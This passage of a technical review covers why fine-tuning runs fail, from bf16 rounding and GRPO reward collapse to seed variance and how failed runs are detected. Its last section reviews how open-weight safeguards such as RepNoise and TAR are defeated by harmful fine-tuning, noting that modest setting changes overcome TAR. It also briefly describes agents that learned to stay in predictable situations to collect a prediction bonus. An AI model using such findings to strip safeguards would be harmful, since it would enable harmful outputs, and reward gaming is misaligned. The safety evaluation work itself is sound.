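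For most users, the learning rate matters more than any of these refinements. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 variants in over 3,000 experiments and found that well-tuned plain LoRA matched or beat most of them. The learning rate affected the results more than the other settings did.

### Does longer pretraining make models fragile?

Developers now pretrain models on far more text than in BERT's time. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the extra pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored higher than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion before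 fine-tuning but lower afterwards, by up to 3 points on instruction-following and about 2 on general benchmarks. The researchers call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

These checkpoints came from a single pretraining run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text seen. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, letting the rate fall to zero in every run. They found that adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more harm the longer a model had been pretrained, as did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

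A lower learning rate for fine-tuning can compensate, but not always. Springer and colleagues tuned the rate for each checkpoint and still found that the longest-trained 30-million-parameter models did worse on a question-classification task and on RTE, the task on which BERT-large so often failed. Performance held up on the other four tasks, although on three of them the model lost more of its general ability.

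A second-order approximation gives a possible reason. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the increase in the pretraining loss as

½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in that direction).

A model forgets four times as much if its weights move twice as far during fine-tuning, or if they move the same distance where the loss curves four times as steeply. One remedy is to look for flatter regions during pretraining by computing each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. When OLMo-2-1B was trained this way for its last 50 billion tokens, it lost 31% less of its general ability after fine-tuning on mathematics.

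Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the steeper curvature to the fall in the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. In fine-tuning, they compared four models of about a billion parameters at equal training loss, and those trained with lower learning rates had kept more of their general ability. Watts and colleagues also found that a shorter learning-rate decay in pretraining reduced forgetting. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, a 2026 study of nine pretrained models, reports that stronger weight decay during pretraining gave better results after fine-tuning and that the best pretrained model was not always the best one to fine-tune.

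It is not yet clear how much this affects large models. Springer and colleagues found no overtraining in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the problem appeared in OLMo-1B at about 2,500. If the problem depends on this ratio, it would appear in a 7-billion-parameter model at about 17 trillion tokens, not much more than the 15 trillion used for Llama-3-8B.

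Overtrained models still learn their task when fine-tuned, but they end up somewhat worse than models with less pretraining. Overtraining does not cause stuck runs or divergence, though steeper curvature could in principle lower the learning rate at which a run diverges. Repeating the Baseten sweep on early and late checkpoints of one model would test this.

### Updates that round to nothing

The closest modern equivalent of a stuck BERT run comes from rounding in low-precision number formats. To save memory, people often store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant bits. Near 0.02, a typical size for BERT's starting weights, neighboring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. An update of 0.00002, the size of BERT's usual learning rate, is less than half that gap, so the result rounds back to the old weight. The next step starts from the same value, so even a thousand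 such updates can leave the weight unchanged.

The standard solution is to keep a second copy of the weights in fp32, a 32-bit format, and add the updates to that copy. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) examined 12 open codebases for fine-tuning robot-control models built on vision-language models. Nine had a default or documented recipe that kept no fp32 copy. Four of these trained full weight matrices this way, and the other five trained LoRA adapters, in two cases along with the module that outputs the robot's actions.

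Singh then trained two of these models with and without the copy and measured how often they completed simulated tasks.

| Model | Learning rate | Most or all weights in bf16 only | With an fp32 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.0001 (default) | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA | 0.00001 | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5 | 0.000025 (default) | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| π0.5 | 0.0000025 | 5.1% | 80.9% |

The gap is largest at low learning rates, where rounding erases the most updates. When Singh stored all of SmolVLA's trainable weights in bf16 and used the lower rate, at least 96% of the updates disappeared at each step checked. After step 2,000 the training loss fell only from 0.69 to 0.66, compared with a final loss of 0.32 with the copy, and the robot succeeded in 0.1% of attempts. (The loss is not a two-class loss, so its closeness to ln 2 is a coincidence.)

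This looks like a stuck BERT run, but the steps are too small to register, whereas BERT's were too large. Lowering the learning rate, which helped BERT, therefore makes this problem worse. The problem can also be hard to see in the loss curve. At the lower rate, π0.5 reached a loss of 0.25 without the copy and 0.19 with it, a small difference given that its success rate was 5% without the copy and 81% with it.

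Language models can have the same problem. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) describes fine-tuning a language model whose weights take only three values when it runs but need finer values during training. With those finer values in bf16, the model scored 0.2%, about 59 points lower than with fp32. The paper does not claim this is typical. Singh also lists less clear-cut cases, including a small language model for which the fp32 copy helped at two learning rates but raised held-out loss at a third, higher one.

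LoRA largely avoids the problem at its usual learning rates, which are higher. Its B matrix also starts at zero, where bf16 numbers are closer together, so even small updates register. Singh estimates that LoRA adapters lose almost no updates as large as the learning rate at rates of 0.0002 to 0.0005, but did not measure smaller updates.

Stochastic rounding is an alternative when memory is too tight for an fp32 copy. It rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct, so many small updates add up. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between this method and fp32 weights in a fine-tuning test.

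The choice of number format also changes which learning rate works best. In *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) fine-tuned only the last k layers of various models and looked for the best rate at each k. The best rate fell in proportion to 1/k with an fp32 copy of the weights, but only in proportion to 1/√k with bf16 weights alone. Going from one trainable layer to 16 would therefore cut the best rate to a sixteenth with the fp32 copy and to a quarter without it. Someone who tunes the rate with bf16 weights and then adds an fp32 copy may find that rate too high.

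### Too much gradient in the lower layers

Low precision can also distort the gradients themselves. Lee computed the first gradient of a LoRA run on Gemma-4-12B in both bf16 and fp32. On prompts with CT images, the two versions agreed closely in the upper layers, but in the lowest third of the layers their cosine similarity was close to zero, meaning they pointed in unrelated directions. Long text prompts gave similar results. Qwen3.8-27B was much less affected.

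On the image prompts, the problem was in three middle layers. The gradient grew by a factor of 11 to 206 from layer 21 down to layer 11, and tiny differences in the model's internal values completely changed the gradient's direction. The lower layers received a large but unreliable gradient, whereas in a stuck BERT run they receive almost none.

Lee then trained the model for 300 steps in several ways, with four seeds for each except the fp32 run, which had one.

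| Training method | Final held-out loss | Median gradient norm | Largest gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, bf16 | 0.336 ± 0.019 | 8.5 | 23,307 |
| Ordinary, fp32 | 0.332 | 7.7 | 39,862 |
| Lower layers left untrained | 0.334 ± 0.003 | 0.73 | 100 |
| Unstable gradient path blocked | 0.296 ± 0.003 | 0.63 | 125 |

None of these runs diverged, despite the enormous spikes. Gradient clipping limited the spikes' effect, and the loss fell from 0.653 to about 0.33 even with ordinary training. But training the lower layers gave no benefit on average until Lee stopped gradients from passing through part of the three middle layers at image positions. Switching to fp32 did not remove the spikes, so low precision was not their main cause. These results cover only one task and one model.

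Numerical precision causes a different problem in training on rewards. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them can assign different probabilities to the same answer. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) nearly eliminates this mismatch by changing the 16-bit format.

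## Does reinforcement-learning fine-tuning collapse for the same reasons?

In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, the model has no example answers to copy. It writes its own answer to a prompt, and a program or another model gives that answer a score, the reward. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In mathematics, the reward is often 1 for a correct final result and 0 for anything else. GRPO, a widely used method, has the model write a group of answers to each prompt and scores every answer against the others:

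advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

Each training step raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one.

From the start, the model learns nothing from some prompts. In some runs, the reward rises for hundreds of steps, then falls and does not recover. Papers on reward training usually call this fall a collapse, although it differs from the collapse of a BERT classifier.

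### When all the answers earn the same reward

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0. Standard implementations then set the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, and the prompt adds nothing to the gradient in any layer. Some runs also include a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and *ExTra* (2026) proves that only this penalty still acts on such a group.

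The model has little left to learn from a prompt when every answer in the group is correct, but it can get stuck when every answer is wrong. If each answer has a 0.1 probability of being correct, all eight in a group will be wrong 43% of the time. At a probability of 0.01, this rises to 92%. Doubling the group to 16 answers lowers these figures only to 19% and 85%.

Even with unlimited answers, the gradient for such a prompt would be small. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that

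size of the gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × σ^(2/3).

Here L is the length of the answer in tokens, γ is an upper limit on how strongly the weights affect the token scores, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's possible answers. If σ falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100, no matter how low the average reward is.

In the simplest case, the model chooses between a right answer, with probability p, and a wrong one. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the right answer's score is p(1 − p), while the gradient of the supervised loss has size 1 − p. At p = 0.01, these are 0.0099 and 0.99. The reward gradient has the extra factor of p because the right answer contributes only when the model produces it, whereas supervised training always supplies it.

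Here the error signal is already weak at the output, whereas with vanishing gradients in BERT it is strong at the output and fades in the layers below. A new two-class classifier would not have this problem, because its predictions start near one half, where p(1 − p) is largest. Adam doesn't help, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

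#### A short supervised phase

Razin and colleagues tested GPT-2 and T5-base, two small older models, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, the models' answers to many prompts received low, nearly identical rewards. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards on these prompts less than on others, and it did worst relative to supervised training on the datasets where such prompts were most common.

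Too few samples could also explain this, since a small sample may miss the rare good answers. To rule that out, the researchers used tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the exact gradient. In one task, a small BERT model rated sentence similarity using six labels. For some examples, they first trained the model on labels that did not include the one it would later need. The model still failed to learn these examples in a reasonable time with reward training, but learned them quickly with supervised training.

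On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, they then compared several remedies:

| Training | Mean reward on the training data |
|---|---|
| Reward training, default settings | 0.101 |
| Higher learning rate, best of three | 0.053 |
| Higher sampling temperature, best of three | 0.077 |
| Bonus for varied outputs, best of three | 0.080 |
| Supervised phase, then reward training | 0.537 |

The supervised phase can be short. With 40% of the usual supervised steps and 1% of the labelled examples, the final reward was 96% of what the full phase achieved. Part of the benefit comes from learning the task directly. But the improvement during reward training was also 5 to 18 times as large after a supervised phase, which suggests that the phase restored the missing gradients.

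#### Skipping the uninformative prompts

A common remedy for GRPO is dynamic sampling, introduced in *DAPO* (2025) by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It discards any prompt whose generated answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps trying new prompts until the batch is full. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO scored 30. Several other changes together raised the score to 42, and dynamic sampling, added last, raised it to 50. Those last eight points may partly depend on the earlier changes.

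Dynamic sampling still has to generate the answers it discards. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this extra computation as heavy and instead predicts each prompt's difficulty before generating anything. The DAPO team argue that the extra generation need not matter, because the longest answers usually determine the generation time, and their run reached the same score sooner. Neither method teaches the model to solve a prompt on which it always fails. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists methods that can learn from groups of answers that all fail, such as basing advantages on how uncertain the model was at each token.

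### Two programs with different probabilities

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning usually uses one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Answers sampled from the first program's probabilities therefore give a biased gradient when the second program computes it.

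Small differences can build up over a long answer. If one program gave every token a probability 0.1% higher than the other did, an answer of 8,000 tokens would be about 3,000 times as likely under the first. In practice, the differences vary in sign and partly cancel.

The best evidence that this mismatch causes collapses comes from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. They compared vLLM, a standard generation program, with one they wrote to match the training program's probabilities exactly. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the AIME 2024 reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the exact program, the two rewards reached 0.753 and 0.534.

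The researchers also trained the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. The exact program kept its training reward around 0.93. In one vLLM run, the reward fell to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. Two more seeds led to the same conclusion. The average mismatch in these runs was small, but for a few tokens the two probabilities differed by a factor of up to about 2.7. In a separate test of the first ten steps, 17.3% of token probabilities moved opposite to the direction their advantage required, compared with none under the exact program.

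#### Correcting the gradient

The standard correction multiplies each token's gradient by the token's probability in the training program divided by its probability in the generation program. This removes the bias at each token, but a few very large ratios can make the gradient extremely noisy. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the ratios in a mixture-of-experts model after reward training. Their theoretical limit on the error was more than 20 times as high with the correction as without it. Mixture-of-experts models have the largest ratios because a tiny rounding difference can send a token through different sub-networks in the two programs.

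Most methods therefore cap the ratio or ignore tokens where it is too large. A fixed cap treats tokens unevenly. Suppose the two programs' log-odds differ by 1 for each of two tokens. The ratio is 1.86 for a token to which the training program gives a probability of 0.5, but only 1.02 for one to which it gives 0.99. A cap at 1.5 would apply to the first token but not the second. Yu, Zhao and colleagues tighten the cap as the probability rises, and this gave the best average accuracy on all three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

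With Qwen3-1.7B, capping the token ratios and rejecting whole answers with a large total mismatch gave results close to those of the exact program. But the researchers needed the exact program to know which settings worked.

#### Changing the number format

A simpler remedy is to switch to fp16, which rounds less. Most training uses bf16, which has eight significant bits, while fp16 has eleven. The next number after 1 is 1.0078 in bf16 and 1.00098 in fp16. But fp16 covers a much narrower range, so very small gradients can round to zero unless the software scales them up first. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, the switch made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

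The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it initially solved in 20% to 80% of attempts. Since the model could already solve every problem some of the time, a sound method should approach 100%. With bf16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another before collapsing. The only correction that stayed stable in bf16 reached 95%, compared with 99% for fp16. With LoRA, the bf16 run still collapsed after about 600 steps, while the fp16 run remained stable.

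Using fp16 does not always prevent collapse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base and saw similar collapses in both formats. The mismatch grew during training along with the noise in the gradients, and lowering the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001 suppressed the mismatch. By their analysis, a learning rate ten times lower reduces progress per step about tenfold but reduces the harm from noise a hundredfold.

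They also observed that answers grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, about 200 steps before the collapse. The bias they derive can grow with the square of an answer's length, so tripling the length can multiply the bias by nine. Their remedy starts halving the learning rate soon after answers lengthen. Starting at step 204 prevented the collapse, while starting at step 250 only delayed it.

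These results are compatible with the exact-program experiment. Rounding creates the mismatch, and large, noisy updates seem to move the model to weights where the same rounding does more damage. Fp16 reduces the initial error but doesn't remove it, which may be enough for some models but not others. Running the Qwen3-4B-Base experiment with the exact program would show whether the collapse requires any mismatch.

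### When the answers become alike

Reward training can also make a model's answers less varied. Researchers usually track this by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and close to zero when it is nearly certain of one. In the DAPO team's first GRPO runs, entropy fell quickly and some groups contained almost identical answers. Such answers tend to earn equal rewards, so a loss of variety can lead to zero advantages.

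*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) traces the loss partly to the reward itself, which is the same however the model divides its probability among correct answers. Suppose a model gives one correct solution a probability of 0.6, another 0.3, and a wrong one 0.1. The average reward is 0.9. The gradient for each solution's score is its probability times the difference between its reward and this average:

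0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and 0.1 × (−0.9) = −0.09.

Both correct solutions gain, but the score of the more common one rises twice as fast, so its lead grows although neither is better.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) counted the distinct correct solutions, beyond the first one, that a model found in eight attempts. After training with GRPO or a close variant, this number fell by 98% to 99% in a model with half a billion parameters and by 42% to 72% in larger ones. It could fall even when the model solved more problems. Such a run has not failed in the way BERT runs do, but the model gains less from repeated attempts.

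The harm depends on the prompt. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that reward training helps when the model's most common answer is already correct, and hurts when the correct answer is present but less common. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts would almost certainly solve it in 256. For someone who can run that many attempts, most updates therefore only make the answers less varied.

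#### Keeping the answers varied

GRPO normally cuts off a token's gradient once its probability has grown by a set limit, usually 20%. A token at 0.01 can therefore rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can approach 1. The DAPO team raised the upper limit to 28%, which increased entropy and added two points on AIME. *UloRL* (2025) instead leaves out of training the tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high probability, and entropy then rose rather than fell. A higher sampling temperature, which makes the model choose less likely tokens more often, only delays the decline in entropy, according to work cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025).

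Higher entropy is not a goal in itself. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that its relation to performance depends heavily on the task. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared six training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its models still solved 61% and 71% of a set of mathematics problems. Entropy was also generally higher in wrong answers than in correct ones, so some of the fall in entropy may reflect fewer mistakes.

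One of their 7-billion-parameter runs did collapse. Its accuracy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, although its training method was designed to preserve entropy. The answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that gave a final result in the required form fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every group then contained only failures, so most updates had no reward signal and the run stayed near zero. The missing gradients probably prevented a recovery, but they did not cause the collapse. Each method had only one run per model size, so the method may not be the cause either.

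### Agents that either collapse or excel

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (July 2026) reported a case where the random seed determined whether training failed completely or produced the best result. Wang used GRPO to train Qwen3 models as agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. An agent earned a reward only if it completed the task, so groups in which every attempt failed were common. To give the agents more to learn from, Wang had them predict what they would observe after each action.

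Rewarding accurate predictions made the agents collapse, because GRPO magnifies small differences between failed attempts. If four failed attempts earn prediction bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Bonuses ten times smaller would give the same advantages, so reducing the bonus doesn't help. The agents learned to stay in predictable situations and stopped completing tasks. The 4-billion-parameter agent ended with a success rate of 1.0%. When Wang removed the division by the standard deviation, the agent reached 51.6%, about the same as the 49.5% of an agent without the bonus.

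Wang also tried teaching the predictions through an additional supervised loss, leaving the reward unchanged. None of the ten runs at 4 billion parameters collapsed. At 8 billion, the outcome depended on the seed:

| Seed | What happened | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | collapsed at steps 15 to 20 and never recovered | 0% |
| 42 | fell to zero at steps 20 to 30, then recovered | 85.0% |
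| 96 | reached 71.9%, then collapsed at about step 85 | 0% |

The same model without the added loss scored 45.0%. In the run with seed 0, every group eventually contained only failed attempts, so the task reward could no longer guide the agent, but the supervised loss kept acting on it.

Wang argues that this collapse differs from the seed variance in BERT. In Wang's view, ordinary seed variance would scatter the scores, whereas each of these runs ended in one of two distinct states. Both collapsed runs ended in the same state, although they reached it at different times.

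That contrast is weaker than it sounds, because BERT's scores often had two peaks as well. A better reason to distinguish the two kinds of failure is that a typical failed BERT run never learns the task, whereas the agent with seed 96 was doing very well before it collapsed.

Wang's control runs suggest that the strength and content of the supervised loss matter. With seed 0, halving the weight of the loss prevented the collapse and gave a success rate of about 65%. A run with shuffled, and therefore mostly wrong, prediction targets also did not collapse and reached 79.3%. But if two-thirds of runs collapse regardless of the targets, two runs would both avoid collapse 11% of the time. Three seeds are also too few to estimate how often the original recipe fails.

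### What carries over from BERT

The older explanation works best for what happens after a run has gone wrong. In a collapsed classifier, the gradients from the two classes cancel. In a collapsed GRPO run, the answers in a group all earn the same reward, so their advantages are zero. Both leave the model with little signal to learn from, so the run tends to stay where it is. Prompts that the model can't solve at the outset are an exception, because the missing gradient is the original problem.

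Update size still matters. A lower learning rate stabilised Qwen3-4B-Base, and a weaker supervised loss rescued one of Wang's agents. BERTAdam's missing bias correction is an unlikely cause, since standard optimisers now include the correction and the collapses linked to mismatch came hundreds of steps into training.

These explanations do not involve the loss of signal between the top and bottom layers, which is central to the account of BERT, or a randomly initialised output layer, which these models do not have. Restarting a failed BERT run with another seed often worked, but it is unlikely to prevent a collapse caused by mismatch, because the new run would use the same two programs.

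## How can a failing run be caught, and what follows if it is missed?

A failed fine-tuning run usually ends without an error message. The software still saves a model and an evaluation script still gives it a score, so somebody has to look for the problem.

### Four warning signs

The training loss is the simplest thing to check. If a classifier's loss stays at the chance value, the model has learned nothing from its inputs. This is easy to see on RTE, where a stuck model's loss is almost the same for every batch, but harder to see on MRPC. A model that gives "paraphrase" a probability of 0.68 for every MRPC pair has a loss of 0.39 on the paraphrases and 1.14 on the other pairs. With batches of 16, the loss varies by about 0.09 on either side of 0.63, so you have to average about 100 steps to see whether it is falling.

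A flat loss in the first steps is weak evidence that a run is failing. Even the successful RTE run that Mosbach and colleagues recorded had small gradients in its lower layers until about step 70.

For generative models, the baseline is the loss before fine-tuning instead of the chance value. The absolute loss is a poor guide to whether a run has failed. Across O'Neill and colleagues' four datasets, the number of answer tokens explained about 60% of the variation in final loss, while the loss before fine-tuning explained only 1% or 2%.

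The next check is to count how often the model predicts each label on the development set. If every example gets the same label, the model is in a collapsed state, though a healthy run may pass through this state early on. The model may still have learned something, since it might give true paraphrases higher probabilities than other pairs but put every pair above one half. Sorting the examples by probability would reveal this, and raising the cut-off would fix it.

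Even if the predicted labels vary, the run may have reached a degenerate solution, and only the score can show this. RTE's development set is so small that a run must score about 58% to give fair confidence that it beats the 53% baseline.

Gradient norms take more work to check, because one has to record them for each layer. Training software often logs a single norm for the whole network, which the top layers can dominate. If the top layers have a norm of 1 and the lower layers a norm of 0.001, the overall norm is 1.0000005, and the run looks healthy. Large gradients at the top and tiny ones below match the pattern in failed BERT runs, whereas tiny gradients everywhere may only mean that the model already fits its training data. Neither pattern identifies the cause, because gradients that cancel across a batch produce the same small norm as gradients that have vanished.

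The last sign is a validation loss that ends well above its lowest value. O'Neill and colleagues use this difference to measure instability, but overfitting produces it too. The training loss keeps falling when a model overfits but rises when a run diverges, so it can be used to distinguish the two. Comparing the final validation loss with its minimum doesn't catch a stuck run, because the loss never moves. Divergence can also go unnoticed if the software keeps only the best checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Some diverged runs in the Baseten study had a checkpoint that briefly looked competitive.

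Validation loss is more useful for comparing runs of one recipe than for comparing models. O'Neill and colleagues found that, for a fixed model, dataset and recipe, answers tended to be graded higher when the loss was lower, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. The relationship did not carry over from one model family to another.

### Starting many runs and finishing a few

Dodge and colleagues noticed that bad runs often stand out early. On CoLA, they could have identified the failing runs halfway through the first epoch. On all three small tasks, a run's rank partway through the first epoch predicted its final rank well. On the much larger SST dataset, this took two epochs.

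They therefore proposed starting t runs, training each for a fraction f of its full length, and finishing only the p runs with the best validation scores. If a full run takes s steps, the total cost is

(t × f + p × (1 − f)) × s.

To find good values, they simulated the procedure 50,000 times using their 2,100 finished runs. For MRPC and a budget of 20 full runs, the best choice was to start 41 runs, stop 30 of them after 30% of the training, and finish the other 11:

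41 × 0.3 + 11 × 0.7 = 12.3 + 7.7 = 20.

Finishing all 41 runs would have taken about twice as much compute. In general, it worked well to finish about half as many runs as the compute budget would cover and to start far more.

The gains over finishing all 20 runs were small but fairly consistent across tasks and budgets. They are probably slightly overstated, because Dodge and colleagues chose the settings and measured the gains on the same runs. The procedure also does not make failures rarer. Few BERT runs fail when bias correction is on, and Zhang and colleagues argue that many restarts are then unnecessary.

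Stopping the weaker runs early works only if runs keep their early ranking, which they may not do when models are trained on rewards. Among Wang's household agents, stopping runs early could easily have discarded the one that later did best and kept one that later collapsed.

A simpler option for someone who needs only one working classifier is to restart any run that is still at chance level after 30% of its steps. If 48% of runs fail, as with BERTAdam on RTE, and all the failures are recognisable by then, getting a working model takes the equivalent of 1.9 full runs on average without the check and 1.3 with it.

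### Picking the best of many seeds

Both versions of the procedure use validation scores to choose a model, and the best score becomes less trustworthy as the number of candidates grows. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the chosen model's test score eventually fell as the number of candidates grew, so they recommend only five or ten runs.

When the validation set is small, a run can score best by chance. Zhang and colleagues split the RTE development set in half, which left about 139 examples for choosing a model. If all the runs are equally good and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the figure estimated earlier for a test set of that size, the best of five runs will look 2.6 points better than it is, on average. The best of ten will look 3.4 points better, and the best of 50 about 5 points.

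Luck of this kind explains why the test score stops rising, but not why it falls. The fall may be a result of how the simulation worked, which was to draw candidates with replacement from a fixed pool of 50 models. With 50 draws, the model with the highest validation score in the pool is among the candidates 64% of the time, so the right-hand end of the curve depends heavily on that one model's test score.

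The advice is still sound because a few runs are enough to find a working model. Even if 48% of runs fail, five runs include at least one success more than 97% of the time.

### When the other method's runs fail

A method can look better than it is because the runs it is compared with have failed. Much of mixout's apparent advantage came from comparing it with a baseline that lacked bias correction. The number of seeds can also change the ranking of models. The best of the 625 BERT runs on MRPC scored 91.4, above the published results for the newer models XLNet (89.2), RoBERTa (90.9) and ALBERT (90.9). Earlier papers had reported 88.0 and 90.7 for BERT with the same set-up.

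A badly chosen learning rate is enough to cause this, even if the baseline doesn't collapse. He and colleagues compared LoRA with its variants on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1 and plain LoRA scored 52.8. LoRA-GA's first gradients are about 100 times as large as plain LoRA's, which helps when the learning rate is too low, but the advantage disappears at better rates.

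Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, examined 64 earlier studies of LoRA variants and found that 46 presented results at a single fixed learning rate. They then tuned plain LoRA and nine variants separately, on models with up to 13 billion parameters, and the best scores were within 1% to 2% of each other. In one set of mathematics runs, the best and worst methods were only 0.84 points apart, although a variant called PiSSA needed a learning rate ten times lower than plain LoRA. PiSSA starts from a point where the loss curves more steeply, so large steps overshoot sooner. Any single rate shared by all the methods would have favoured some of them.

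Ordinary variation between seeds can mislead in the same way. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* initially compared training recipes on the assumption that running a recipe twice would give the same score. Rerunning one recipe with new seeds later showed that the variation from training was about twice as large as the error bar the paper would normally have quoted. Some of the differences it had been reporting were smaller than this variation.

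Sampling adds a second source of chance in generative models, because their answers vary from one evaluation to the next. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each, without retraining them. The standard deviation of their scores ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was especially large on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. A new training seed and a new evaluation seed can each change the score, and an experiment must vary them separately to show which one did.

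### When a safety test depends on a training run

Some safety tests consist of a fine-tuning run. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and train it further, which can remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have therefore developed safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning. To test one, they fine-tune the protected model on harmful material and measure how harmful it becomes. If that run fails for an unrelated reason, the model stays harmless and the safeguard appears to have worked.

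*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined two such safeguards. RepNoise tries to turn the model's internal representations of harmful material into noise, and TAR trains the model to withstand simulated tampering. The original test of RepNoise kept the training data in a fixed order, so it had no randomness. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran the test five times per setting. The published results fell within the range of these runs, but in several settings the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. Results for TAR also varied across five seeds, and the most successful runs recovered most of the hazardous knowledge that the safeguard was supposed to remove.

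Both safeguards also did worse when Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used training program, and modest changes to the training settings could defeat TAR more reliably. In some of the original TAR tests, the gradients exploded in the first few steps and the loss shot up. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting large updates damaged the model. When they made early training more stable, the spike mostly disappeared, and so did the resistance. Part of TAR's apparent durability may therefore have come from failed runs, caused by oversized first steps much like those of BERTAdam.

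The average over seeds is the wrong summary for this kind of test, because an attacker can try again and needs only one success. If a single attempt has a 20% chance of working, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five attempts will work.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for the most damaging settings instead of testing one configuration. It runs 40 trials for each combination of model and attack, across 21 open-weight models and nine attacks. It counts an attack only if the model's score on a general knowledge test falls by no more than 10%, which excludes runs that break the model. At least one attack worked well on every model, including five with added safeguards. *TamperTest* instead measures the model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning, which could help distinguish a safeguard that holds from a run that breaks down at the start.

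#### A ranking that depended on one seed

Papers still report safety results from a single seed. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) used one seed to compare their own safeguard, BECON, with RepNoise. RepNoise did better in two settings, so they repeated those with two more seeds. The table gives the harmful score after fine-tuning; lower is better.

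| Setting | Safeguard | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 |
| Longer training | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| Higher learning rate | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 |
| Higher learning rate | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 |

RepNoise won only with the first seed. Its low scores with that seed could mean that the safeguard worked or that the fine-tuning run failed, and the training loss would help to tell which. Nguyen and colleagues repeated only the settings in which their own method had lost, so the single-seed comparisons that their method won might depend just as much on the seed.

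BECON is designed to make harmful fine-tuning fail. It flattens the loss on harmful examples so that their gradients are small and the run gets stuck. The supporting theory assumes plain gradient descent, so the protection from small gradients may be weaker with Adam, whose steps hardly depend on the gradients' scale. In the experiments, which used a form of Adam, BECON was less effective as fine-tuning became longer or more aggressive.

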